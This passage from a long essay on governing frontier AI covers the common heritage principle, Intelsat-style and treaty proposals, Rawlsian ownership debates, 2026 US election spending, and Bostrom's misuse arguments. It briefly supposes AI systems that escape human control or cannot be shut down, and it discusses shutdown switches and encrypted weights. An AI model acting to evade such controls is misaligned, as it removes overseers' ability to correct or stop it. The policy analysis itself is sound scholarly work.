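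The all-affected principle handles that case better. Nozick's example doesn't defeat it, because a woman has the right to decide whom she marries, while a developer has no comparable right to put strangers at risk. The principle also doesn't have to lead to a world vote on everything, since how polite a chatbot is in Danish hardly matters outside Denmark. It gives good grounds for global control of a few decisions, such as whether to train a system that nobody could reliably shut down.

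### Pardo's seabed

States have applied the common heritage principle mainly to the deep ocean floor, where metal-rich lumps lie beyond any country's waters. On 1 November 1967, Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned the General Assembly that new technology would let a few rich states seize the seabed, arm it and mine it. He proposed a treaty to make the seabed the common heritage of mankind and an agency to manage it. *The Common Heritage of Mankind* (1993) recounts that the Group of 77, an alliance of developing states, saw a chance to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. The General Assembly endorsed the idea in 1970, and in 1982 negotiators wrote it into Part XI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

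Under the United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*, all rights in deep-seabed minerals belong to mankind as a whole, and the International Seabed Authority acts on its behalf. Lawyers usually identify five elements in the common heritage principle.

| Element | On the deep seabed | What it could mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| No appropriation | No state or company may own any part of it | Nobody could have exclusive control of the most powerful systems |
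| Common management | The Seabed Authority licenses exploration and mining | An international body would decide whether to train and release such systems |
| Shared benefits | The Authority must share the proceeds fairly, with special regard to developing countries | Every country would get income or access |
| Peaceful use | States may use the area only for peaceful purposes | Members would ban some military uses |
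| Care for the future | The Authority must protect marine life from mining | Managers would avoid choices that later generations could not reverse |

Part XI at first gave the Authority strong powers. A company that wanted to mine had to propose two sites of equal value, and the Authority would keep one for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. Companies also had to offer the Enterprise their technology on fair commercial terms. Production limits protected countries that mined the same metals on land. President Reagan refused to sign, and most industrial states stayed out.

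In 1994, a few months before the Convention came into force, negotiators rewrote these rules. They dropped the production limits and the duty to hand over technology, and initially limited the Enterprise to joint ventures. They also changed the voting on the Authority's 36-member Council. Some members sit in groups of four that represent particular interests, such as the largest investors in seabed mining, and three members of any such group can block a decision even if the other 33 Council members support it. Most industrial states then joined. The seabed still belonged to everyone in law, but the states best able to mine it had gained much more control over the mining.

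The United States won many of these concessions and still did not join. Under its own 1980 seabed mining law, it claims the right to license its citizens to mine in international waters as a freedom of the high seas. The Canadian firm The Metals Company turned to this law in 2025 because the Authority had not finished its mining rules, according to Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026). In May 2026 American officials certified the company's application to explore 122,000 square kilometres of seabed, which the company thinks holds about a billion tons of nodules. A separate application covers commercial mining. Conservation groups sued in September over one of the exploration applications because officials had released none of the supporting documents for public review, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump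 Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company expected a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December.

If officials approve the permit, a company could mine the common heritage without permission from the body that manages it. Members of the Convention may not recognize such a claim, and they could refuse to buy the metal, but they could not easily stop the ships. The Moon Agreement of 1979, which extended the principle to the Moon's resources, has even less support. Fewer than twenty states belong to it, and none of them is the United States, Russia or China. States have found it much easier to declare something common heritage before anyone could profit from it than to keep to the principle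 afterwards.

### Models are made, not found

Unlike seabed nodules, which nobody made and which lie outside every country's borders, AI models are built by engineers and run in data centres under national law. Copying a model takes nothing from anyone, whereas a nodule that one company takes is gone. A developer can fairly say that building its model did not leave the rest of humanity with less of anything.

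That is a good reply to the claim that humanity owns the model, but it doesn't settle who should have the power the model provides. People can copy weights without limit, but they can't all have the final say over the same system. And if someone builds a system that escapes human control, people who would have chosen differently can't opt out of the consequences. Common heritage therefore fits a few decisions about AI better than it fits the models themselves.

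Governments have already extended the idea of common heritage to something that can be copied. In 1997 UNESCO's members declared the human genome the heritage of humanity "in a symbolic sense", but they set up no authority to manage it. A similarly symbolic declaration about AI would do little for a ChatGPT user in Nairobi. Because models can be copied, their makers can share a safe one by publishing its weights, and no authority has to ration it. Doing this with a dangerous model would permanently end common management of it.

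Another argument starts from the training data, which Furendal treats as a commons in defending a citizens' fund. But the people who wrote the data come from all over the world, and many are dead. A fund that paid only Americans would leave out the Indian programmers and Brazilian novelists whose work helped train the models. If the argument is sound, it supports a claim by everyone, which no single country's fund could satisfy.

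The argument from shared inheritance may apply too widely, however, because every inventor uses inherited knowledge. The economist Herbert Simon suggested in 2000 that about 90 per cent of income in rich societies came from social capital, including accumulated knowledge. If a shared inheritance gives humanity a right to govern AI models, it seems to give the same right over most factories. A defender could answer that AI developers use people's actual words, often to compete with the people who wrote them, but this strengthens the claim to payment more than the claim to control.

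Some communities also don't want their heritage treated as a common resource. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected hundreds of hours of spoken Māori and refused to give the recordings to foreign companies because it preferred to build its own speech tools. Developing countries came to a similar view about seeds. In 1983 a UN agreement called plant genetic resources a heritage of mankind that should be freely available, and companies could collect seeds in poor countries and sell improved varieties back to them. By 1992 the same countries had insisted on a treaty that recognized each state's rights over its own biological resources. Calling something common heritage helps whoever is best equipped to exploit it, unless an authority also manages it and shares the proceeds.

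### Who votes and who holds the technology

An international body can give countries votes without giving them the technology, or the other way round. The following models include three from history and two recent proposals for AI.

| Model | Who votes | Who holds the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (never adopted) | UN members, with no veto over punishing violators | An international authority that owns or manages every dangerous nuclear activity |
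| CERN, from 1954 | Member states, with one vote each | The organization, which publishes its results |
| Intelsat, from 1964 | Member states, in proportion to use | Intelsat owned the satellites, and an American company managed them |
| "Intelsat for AGI", 2026 proposal | Countries, in proportion to their shares; the United States has 52 per cent of the shares | Nine founding states, each with part of the encrypted weights |
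| Framework convention, 2024 proposal | A political council, through a globally representative process | Licensed developers, or a joint laboratory for riskier systems |

Bernard Baruch presented his plan as the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Under the plan, the United States would give them up once international control was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. An AI treaty would face the same argument about who goes first, since China would not want to stop training frontier models in return for an American promise to share control later.

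CERN avoided this problem by doing no military work and publishing its findings. Each member state has one vote, although richer members pay more. This equality is attractive, but CERN's openness suits particle physics better than it would suit an AI model that could design a pathogen.

Intelsat, which ran the first global satellite network, gave much more weight to power. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed the agreement of members holding another 12.5 per cent. On budgets, contracts and launches, this requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together held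 exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously. They had reached agreement quickly because the terms included a promise to renegotiate, and in 1973 the new terms capped the American share at 40 per cent.

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill adapts this to artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. They would ban training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work. The United States would own 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Most decisions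 would need a simple majority. Major decisions, such as which values the models follow and when to release them, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

The founders' rule matters because the United States could end up meeting the two-thirds rule by itself. Outsiders could buy up to 23 per cent of the shares, but companies among them would get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, at most 77 per cent of the shares would carry votes, and the American 52 per cent would be at least 67.5 per cent of those. Only the other founders could then stop the United States. MacAskill's draft treaty mentions the two-thirds rule but leaves out the founders' rule, so the allies would need to insist on adding it.

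Countries that stayed outside the project but agreed not to train frontier models would share 10 per cent of the equity, half divided equally and half by population. If every country qualified, Kenya would get about 0.06 per cent of the total equity, while a seat on the governing board would require more than 1 per cent. MacAskill admits that his choice of founders is unjust to most of the world's people, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to one country deciding everything. The proposal falls far short of common heritage because it would share American control with only a few allies.

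Cass-Beggs and colleagues come closer with their proposal for a framework convention. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* describes this kind of treaty as a two-step process in which states first agree on general duties and then specify them in separate protocols. An early protocol on safety would sort AI systems into four tiers. Those with negligible global risk would need no common rules. Developers of the next tier would need a licence that met global standards. Only a joint international laboratory could build the third, and nobody could build the fourth until someone found a way to make it safe. A council would set the thresholds, with a scientific commission to advise it, an agency to inspect and a tribunal to settle disputes. This scheme gives a world body control only where the danger is worldwide, which suits the all-affected principle. Who could build a system would then depend largely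 on how the council voted when it decided between the second and third tiers.

### What governments have agreed so far

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for 2026 and 2027. The panel can give advice and the Dialogue is a forum for discussion, but neither can stop a developer. Before the first meeting, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) made an ambitious proposal that governments work towards a common framework for evaluating frontier models while preserving national sovereignty, but it did not call for shared control.

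The Council of Europe went further in September 2024, when it opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature. States outside Europe may also join, as the research institute GPPi explains. But Cass-Beggs and colleagues note that each country can decide how far the treaty applies to private companies, which build nearly all frontier models.

China wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. But in September 2025 an American official, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally.

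The United States and China have preferred to talk to each other. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* gives Beijing's account). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to share (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen that November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also cover methods for testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

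After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would check that the other complied. Two days before Trump arrived, his officials had tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. An incident channel could still prevent a war that began with a runaway agent. But it would not change who controls the models, and the other 190 or so countries have no part in it.

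### Whether powerful states would join

MacAskill and Hadshar use the example of satellites to answer sceptics who doubt that the United States would share a technology in which it leads. They note that it led in satellites too, but chose an international project without much pressure from its allies because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War. It also needed other countries to build or permit ground stations. It depends on other countries even more for AI, since the Netherlands makes essential chip-making machines and South Korea makes memory chips. MacAskill suggests that allies could threaten to withhold these supplies. He accepts that this sounds unlikely today, but expects governments to behave very differently if they believe that AGI is close.

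Speed is another difficulty. Fifteen years passed between Pardo's speech and the Law of the Sea Convention, and another twelve before it came into force. Intelsat took about two years, but far fewer states were involved. A treaty would also need inspectors who could tell what large data centres were doing, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues concede that much of the technology for this is not ready. Intelsat is therefore reasonable evidence that a club of allies could work, but much weaker evidence that a body open to everyone could form in time, or that China would accept the club's rules. The Soviet Union stayed outside Intelsat and built its own satellite system, which remained small, but China is much closer to the frontier in AI than the Soviet Union was in satellites.

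### Whether dictatorships should have a vote

If each state has one vote, a dictator can cast his country's vote without consulting its people, so he gains a say over AI and they don't. MacAskill has other reasons for preferring a coalition of democracies. He thinks democracies are more likely than dictatorships to reflect on moral questions and to compromise. He also expects democratic leaders to demand checks on one another, since few of them want to become dictators and each would fear domination by the others.

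MacAskill acknowledges that leaving dictatorships out would make China less likely to take part, and that the coalition might end up racing it. Exclusion would also leave more than a billion Chinese people exposed to decisions that nobody made on their behalf. It would be better to give different members different powers. Every state could have the right to inspect dangerous projects and object to them, while only states with free elections could vote on the models' values. Inspection would protect a dictator's subjects as well as the dictator, without giving him the models' weights.

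Some places could also go to ordinary people. In 2021 organizers used a lottery to choose 100 people from around the world for a Global Assembly on climate change. Such an assembly could advise on AI without going through governments, although members from police states might not feel free to disagree with their governments.

### Whether the world body could become the master

Immanuel Kant hoped for a peaceful league of states, but in 1795 he warned that a single world monarchy would become a soulless despotism. Nobody could flee a tyrannical world authority the way people can flee a tyrannical country, whose neighbours can shelter them and publish what they say. If the authority also ran the only superhuman AI, there might be no other power able to resist it. On Pettit's view, this would be domination on the largest possible scale, even if the authority began with good intentions.

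Defenders can reply that the danger depends on what the body does. An inspectorate that can forbid dangerous training but builds nothing itself has less power than a laboratory with a monopoly. Courts could limit it, and member states would keep their own armies and weaker models. This is a good defence of the inspectors in the framework convention, but the joint laboratory still needs a different one.

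In the project MacAskill proposes, the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model weights, and the leaders of each founding state could shut down the data centres. These measures would constrain the United States, which would host half of the computing power. But they protect stored weights better than running ones, because a machine normally has to decrypt a model to run it, and soldiers who seized a data centre might disconnect the shutdown switch.

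His plan would also be temporary, like Intelsat's first agreement. Permanent terms would follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. America gave up its majority in Intelsat, but it had only a satellite network to lose. A country that held most of the votes in a project with AGI would have far more to lose and might be strong enough to refuse. The other founders would be safer if they settled the permanent terms before the project trained any AI models.

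## Whether politics can be protected from AI wealth

Courts, regulators and treaties can restrain AI companies only if their owners can't use their money to weaken the rules. If a society can keep AI wealth from turning into political power, it may be just for a few people to own frontier AI as long as everyone shares the gains. If it can't, ownership has to change. Rawls and his readers have argued about this for decades, mostly with factories, land and banks in mind.

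### Rawls's five regimes

In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), Rawls compared five kinds of society.

| Regime | Who owns the largest productive assets | Rawls's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Laissez-faire capitalism | Private owners, with few limits | Unjust; it doesn't even aim at fair opportunity or fair political influence |
| State socialism with a command economy | A one-party state | Unjust; it doesn't aim to protect equal basic liberties |
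| Welfare-state capitalism | Private owners, often very few, while the state guarantees a minimum income | Unjust, even if the minimum is generous |
| Property-owning democracy | Private owners, widely spread | Can be just |
| Liberal socialism | The public, in a democracy with markets | Can be just |

The third verdict surprised many readers, who had taken *A Theory of Justice* to be a defence of the welfare state. Welfare-state capitalism protects the vote and free speech and may pay good benefits, but it sets no limit on wealth. As a result, Rawls writes, "control of the economy and much of political life rests in few hands" (quoted in Liberal Currents' *The Liberal Democratic Socialism of John Rawls*). He also thought that people who did badly in the market would come to be seen as dependents instead of partners. A country that left its AI companies with their present owners and paid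 everyone a basic income from taxes on the profits would be a welfare-state capitalist society, however large the payments.

A property-owning democracy, an idea Rawls took from the economist James Meade, spreads capital and skills at the start of people's working lives so that fewer people need help later. Its tools include inheritance taxes and good public education. Under liberal socialism, the public owns the major assets, but firms can still compete in markets. In one version, by the economist John Roemer, firms try to maximize profits, everyone receives a share of them, and the state steers investment by offering cheaper credit to the projects voters prefer. Rawls thought a country should choose between the two systems based on its history and traditions.

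### Edmundson's argument for public ownership

Edmundson thinks Rawls should have chosen liberal socialism. His argument has six steps:

1. Justice requires the fair value of the political liberties, or roughly equal chances of political influence whatever a citizen's class.
2. Wealth tends to become political influence, and people with influence tend to use it to gain more of both.
3. Fair value is one of the basic liberties, so the constitution must secure it before ordinary politics begins.
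4. Rules meant to keep private wealth out of politics can't secure it, because wealthy people will use their influence to weaken those rules.
5. Private ownership of the largest productive assets therefore puts fair value at risk, and careful framers of a constitution would not take that risk.
6. The constitution should put those assets in public ownership.

Rawls accepted the second step as common sense. For the third step, he imagined delegates to a constitutional convention who know their society's history but not their own place in it. The delegates would know that constitutional governments have hardly ever tried to secure fair value. Edmundson argues that if they left decisions about ownership to a later legislature, the people voting would know exactly what they stood to gain.

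American law illustrates the fourth step. Congress limited campaign spending in the early 1970s, and in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) the Supreme Court struck down the spending limits as a violation of free speech. Edmundson adds that influence is hard to measure, whereas anyone can check whether the public owns an asset. This is especially true of AI, because nobody knows how many votes a chatbot's answers change, while the ownership of a data centre is, or could be, a matter of record.

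Edmundson's sixth step needs more support than he gives it. Public ownership helps only if the officials who run the assets gain less extra influence than private owners had. A minister in charge of the country's only frontier laboratory would have far more influence than other citizens. Edmundson can reply that voters can remove a minister, while Meta's other shareholders can't outvote Mark Zuckerberg. That is an advantage as long as the minister can't use the laboratory to win the election.

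### Whether frontier AI is such an asset

Edmundson's argument covers only what Lenin called the "commanding heights" of the economy, such as transport, and leaves small businesses in private hands. In Prospect's *The philosophical case for socialism*, he describes the commanding heights as assets whose private ownership inevitably gives the owner inordinate political power.

Large data centres fit this description fairly well, because anyone who wants to train or run a large model needs them, and five companies own most of the world's AI compute. The leading developers also fit it, because they can influence voters directly through their products. Open-weight models don't fit, because anyone may download them, and neither do most small businesses that build on other people's models.

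A state would gain little lasting value from acquiring a model's weights, however, because open models tend to catch up within months. A government that took over a laboratory would have to keep its staff and pay for the next model, or it would soon own very little of value. Public data centres would hold their value longer. OpenAI and Anthropic already rent most of their machines, so a public owner could rent computing capacity to many developers without running their companies. The law would need to fix the rental terms, or officials could punish a developer they disliked by refusing to renew its lease.

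### Thomas's case for spreading ownership

The philosopher Alan Thomas agrees with Edmundson that the constitution must secure fair value. In *Edmundson on Neo-Liberalism*, Thomas (2019) calls it reckless to accept great inequality in return for growth and a decent minimum income. Wealthy people control media, drown out rival messages, fund candidates and run for office themselves. Their interests already align, so they don't need to conspire.

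But Thomas favours a property-owning democracy. In *Republic of Equals* (2017), he argues that people can't use markets to dominate one another if everyone has access to capital. A worker with savings and shares can turn down a bad job, and no small class can afford to buy elections.

Huang and Manning apply this idea to AI in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*. They want to spread capital before advanced AI arrives, because by the time a country needs to tax enormous AI profits, the owners may be powerful enough to avoid the tax. They suggest creating a national AI wealth fund, giving citizens and organizations a basic allocation of compute, and giving truck drivers shares in the companies that replace them. They model these proposals on the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans education and loans for homes and businesses.

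Spreading ownership would shrink the personal fortunes that pay for much political spending. It would do less to limit the companies' own political influence, because each would still need a great deal of capital to train frontier models. Suppose 250 million American adults owned equal shares of an AI company worth $1 trillion. Each stake would be worth $4,000, too little to buy any influence. The managers would still decide what the model refused to do and how much to spend on lobbying, and few shareholders would bother to check. Every voter would also lose money if a safety law cut the company's profits.

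Edmundson also points out that ownership can become concentrated again if people may sell their shares, but preventing sales takes a large bureaucracy. Ownership became concentrated in Russia after the government gave citizens privatization vouchers in 1992 and many sold them cheaply. A wealth fund that nobody can sell avoids this dilemma, but it is closer to public ownership than to Thomas's ideal.

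### Keeping money out of elections

A government could also leave ownership unchanged and keep the money away from politicians. Rawls suggested public funding for parties, limits on private contributions and fairer access to the media. France has banned company donations to candidates and parties since 1995 and caps campaign spending. The philosopher Martin O'Neill argues that such measures could plausibly secure the fair value of the political liberties under several economic systems.

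Stricter campaign finance rules are much harder to adopt in the United States, where court decisions have allowed the growth of super PACs. These committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The failure of American rules is therefore weak evidence about what stricter ones could do.

### Whose opinions become law

The best-known study of unequal influence is a 2014 article by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in American policy and recorded whether the government made each change within four years. The government made about 18 per cent of the changes that one in five affluent people supported and about 45 per cent of those that four in five supported. After accounting for the views of affluent people and the positions of interest groups,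 they found that the views of middle-income people made almost no measurable difference.

Critics used the same data to reach a milder conclusion. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that the affluent and the middle class agreed on about 90 per cent of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven nearly half the time. Omar Bashir showed with simulated data that the original method could greatly underestimate the influence of middle-income people. The original model explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes.

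Gilens answers that agreeing with people who have influence isn't the same as having it. A tenant who wants a new roof will get one if her landlord wants it too, but she doesn't control the repairs. He is right, but this also makes it very hard to tell from these data how much influence either group has. The study is better evidence that affluent people's opinions matter than that everyone else's don't. It is also a poor guide to the influence of AI billionaires, because its "affluent" people were at the 90th percentile of income, a level at which professionals such as dentists are more common than founders of technology companies.

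### AI money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs and related groups fought over AI in the 2026 American elections. The figures in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers | Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president; others in technology | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; other supporters of AI safety |
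| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's success rate means little, because many of its candidates had safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

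Bores, the architect of New York's RAISE Act, lost his Democratic primary in June although his side spent nearly twice as much. His opponents won but lost a planned second gift of $25 million, which Brockman dropped after OpenAI's employees protested. In South Carolina, a heavily Republican state, Senator Darline Graham lost despite more than $4 million from groups linked to Leading the Future. In Florida, the network spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who won the governorship but came out in favour of state AI regulation that its funders opposed. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Elon Musk spent about $224 million in Texas and his side lost nearly every statewide race.

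These results count against the claim that AI wealth can simply buy elections. But fair value concerns people's chances of influence. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million for the 2026 campaign, which a bus driver who cares as much about AI could not do. Both networks also promote AI and get most of their money from technology fortunes. Two thirds of voters told exit pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good, but neither network represented people who wanted much less of it. Those people did have some success in local votes, with voters in 43 cities restricting data centres.

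The spending could also grow. The two networks together spent about $117 million, less than 0.6 per cent of each Anthropic co-founder's stake. Musk's losses suggest that extra money has less and less effect when voters are hostile, though it might have more in a quieter year.

### What happened to particular bills

The industry's record on specific decisions is also mixed.

| Decision | What companies wanted | Result |
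|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | Congress to pass it | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| Connecticut's SB 5, 2026 | The trade group CCIA asked for a veto | The governor signed it |
| Colorado's AI Act of 2024 | Elon Musk's company xAI sued | The state replaced it with a weaker law before any court ruled |
| Sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China | Permission to sell | President Trump agreed after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang |

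Colorado was also facing a lawsuit from the federal Justice Department. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC thought the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements. Huang's success may not last. Lau and colleagues report that House leaders of both parties backed tighter limits on chip exports after the scandal over his resignation and return.

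The industry's clearest win came from the president, out of public view, and its heaviest defeat came in a recorded vote of the whole Senate, though four decisions are too few to establish a rule. The industry's opponents also face a harder task in Congress. A new law normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats in 2027, and it must also pass the House and avoid a presidential veto. A company that prefers no law has to block it at only one of these points, so modest influence may be enough.

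### Power that needs no lobbyist

Companies can also influence governments without asking for anything. In 1977 the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business has a privileged position because governments depend on it for investment and jobs. Officials therefore try to anticipate what investors will do. Political scientists call this structural power.

Suppose a finance minister is considering a levy on a planned data centre. Without the levy, the centre will pay $300 million a year in ordinary taxes. The levy would add $200 million, but the company might build in another country instead. If the minister thinks the chance of that is 40 per cent, her expected revenue with the levy is 0.6 × $500 million, or $300 million, the same as without it. If she thinks the chance is any higher, she will drop the idea, and the company may never learn that she considered it.

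Disclosure rules can't cover this kind of power, because there is no meeting, gift or letter to disclose. A ban on political donations doesn't cover it either. Publishing the minister's calculations would let voters judge them, but the voters might agree with her, since they would also lose the revenue.

The industry sometimes calculates for politicians how much the government would gain from a policy the industry favors. Broadband Breakfast reports an estimate by the chief economist of CCIA, a tech trade group, that overriding state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, mostly in tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions, but it gives legislators who believe it a reason to side with the industry even if the industry gives them no money.

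Structural power has limits. Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein showed in a 1988 model that a government can tax the profits that owners take for themselves without reducing investment once the tax is in place, although investment falls while owners are expecting it. A data centre is hard to move after a company has spent billions building it, and a large market is hard to abandon. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the EU's AI law, but within days he said it had no plans to leave.

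Liberal socialism would reduce this power at home, since a public owner can't threaten to take its data centres abroad, although the country might still need foreign chips and staff. Spreading shares among citizens would not remove it and could increase it, because voters' own dividends would depend on the company's profits. Governments could weaken it without changing ownership by agreeing on a common tax, which would leave the company with fewer places to move to avoid it. In 2021, more than 130 countries backed such a tax, with a minimum rate of 15 per cent on large companies' profits.

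### What would count against each side

There is some evidence that political influence is as unequal in countries with strict campaign rules as in the United States, which would be a problem for people who rely on such rules. Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer found that German policy also followed the views of better-off people more closely, although German parties receive substantial public funding and campaigns cost far less than in the United States. Campaign money therefore can't be the whole explanation. Another possible cause is that most German legislators are well-educated professionals, in which case changing who owns companies might not help much either.

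A single election like that of 2026 can't refute Edmundson, because his framers want security for generations. His case would be much weaker if countries with large private AI companies passed costly rules, enforced them through several changes of government, and responded about equally to rich and poor citizens. He should accept a similar test of his own proposal. If the managers of publicly owned industries win special treatment from politicians as often as private owners do, public ownership doesn't secure fair value.

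Thomas's view would be weaker if AI companies with widely spread shares lobbied as hard and as successfully as founder-controlled ones. To test for structural power, researchers could compare towns that depend on data centres for much of their tax revenue with similar towns that don't. If the dependent towns regulated data centres just as strictly, officials' fear of losing investment would matter less than Lindblom thought.

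## Whether spreading control makes catastrophic misuse more likely

Spreading ownership of AI might protect politics from a few very rich people, but it could also give a dangerous tool to someone who wants to misuse it, meaning to deliberately cause serious harm with it. People who want to restrict the most dangerous capabilities to a few holders worry about such misuse, especially when it could be so destructive that even one case would be unacceptable.

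### Bostrom's urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people can't un-invent things.

Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb out of glass, metal and a battery. It was luck that a real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If bombs were easy to make, nearly everyone would still refuse to blow up a city, but Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would do it whatever happened to them. In a world of 8 billion people, that is more than 8,000 people whom the threat of prison would not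 deter.

Making people more peaceful would not do much to prevent catastrophic misuse. Nobody knows in advance whether a disaster with a new weapon would take one attacker or a million. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between the two, halving the number of willing attackers would prevent disaster in only about 5 per cent of cases (log 2 divided by log 1,000,000). Bostrom's rough figure is 5 or 10 per cent. A society that can't deter willing attackers or change their minds has to limit what they can do.

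According to Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless states become far better at preventive policing or at cooperating with one another. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He thinks it is unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it is true.

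An AI model could help somebody discover a black ball, or let people without training use a weapon that already exists, even if the model is not a black ball itself. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone own a synthesis machine. Hosting an AI model allows similar control, because the provider can see who made a request and refuse it.

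Restriction might even leave people freer, because keeping a few sets of weights secure is a small imposition compared with mass surveillance. Bostrom thinks that once a dangerous capability has spread, the only general protection may be to watch everyone. He imagines each person wearing a camera and microphone around the neck while AI monitors the recordings, and calculates that this would cost $140 a person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He admits that such surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion.

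This is a strong argument if some AI capability really is that destructive and easy to use. But Bostrom also describes technologies that would be dangerous even if very few actors had them, such as one that would let whichever state struck first win a nuclear war almost unharmed.

### Uranium and weights

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group has ever had one. Supporters of restriction can point to this as their best precedent. Governments guard fissile material closely, and a bomb design is useless without it.

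*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) treats AI as similar to nuclear technology in its possible consequences but not in how it spreads. Fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas a model is easy to copy once someone releases the weights. This difference is a reason to restrict a dangerous model before its release, but also to doubt that the restriction can last as long as it has for uranium.

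The compute needed to train a frontier model is the closest thing AI has to uranium, because it is expensive and hard to hide. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains that this lets more and more groups reach a capability that only the richest could once afford. Restricting access to a model therefore delays the spread of its capabilities, and the delay is useful only if somebody uses it to prepare.

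Restricting AI also deprives the public of more than restricting enriched uranium does. Few people have any use for uranium, while a frontier model can teach children, repair software and help doctors. And unlike uranium, which can't defend anyone against a bomb, a model that finds weaknesses in a hospital's computers can help the hospital fix them.

### Adding up many small risks

Suppose each holder of a powerful AI system has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of using it to cause a catastrophe. (The number is invented, since nobody knows the real one.) If *N* holders act independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.001)ᴺ.

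| Holders | Chance in one year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 51 | 5% | 40% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |

Now suppose that a sole holder, with nobody to stop it, has a 5 per cent chance each year of an equally bad abuse, such as seizing power over everyone else. The two risks are equal at about 51 holders. Dispersal is safer than a monopoly below that number and more dangerous above it. On these numbers, a group of ten careful holders would carry a fifth of the risk of a sole holder, so the calculation does not support putting one company or government in charge. However, it optimistically assumes that adding a second holder removes the danger of such abuse, when the two might collude.

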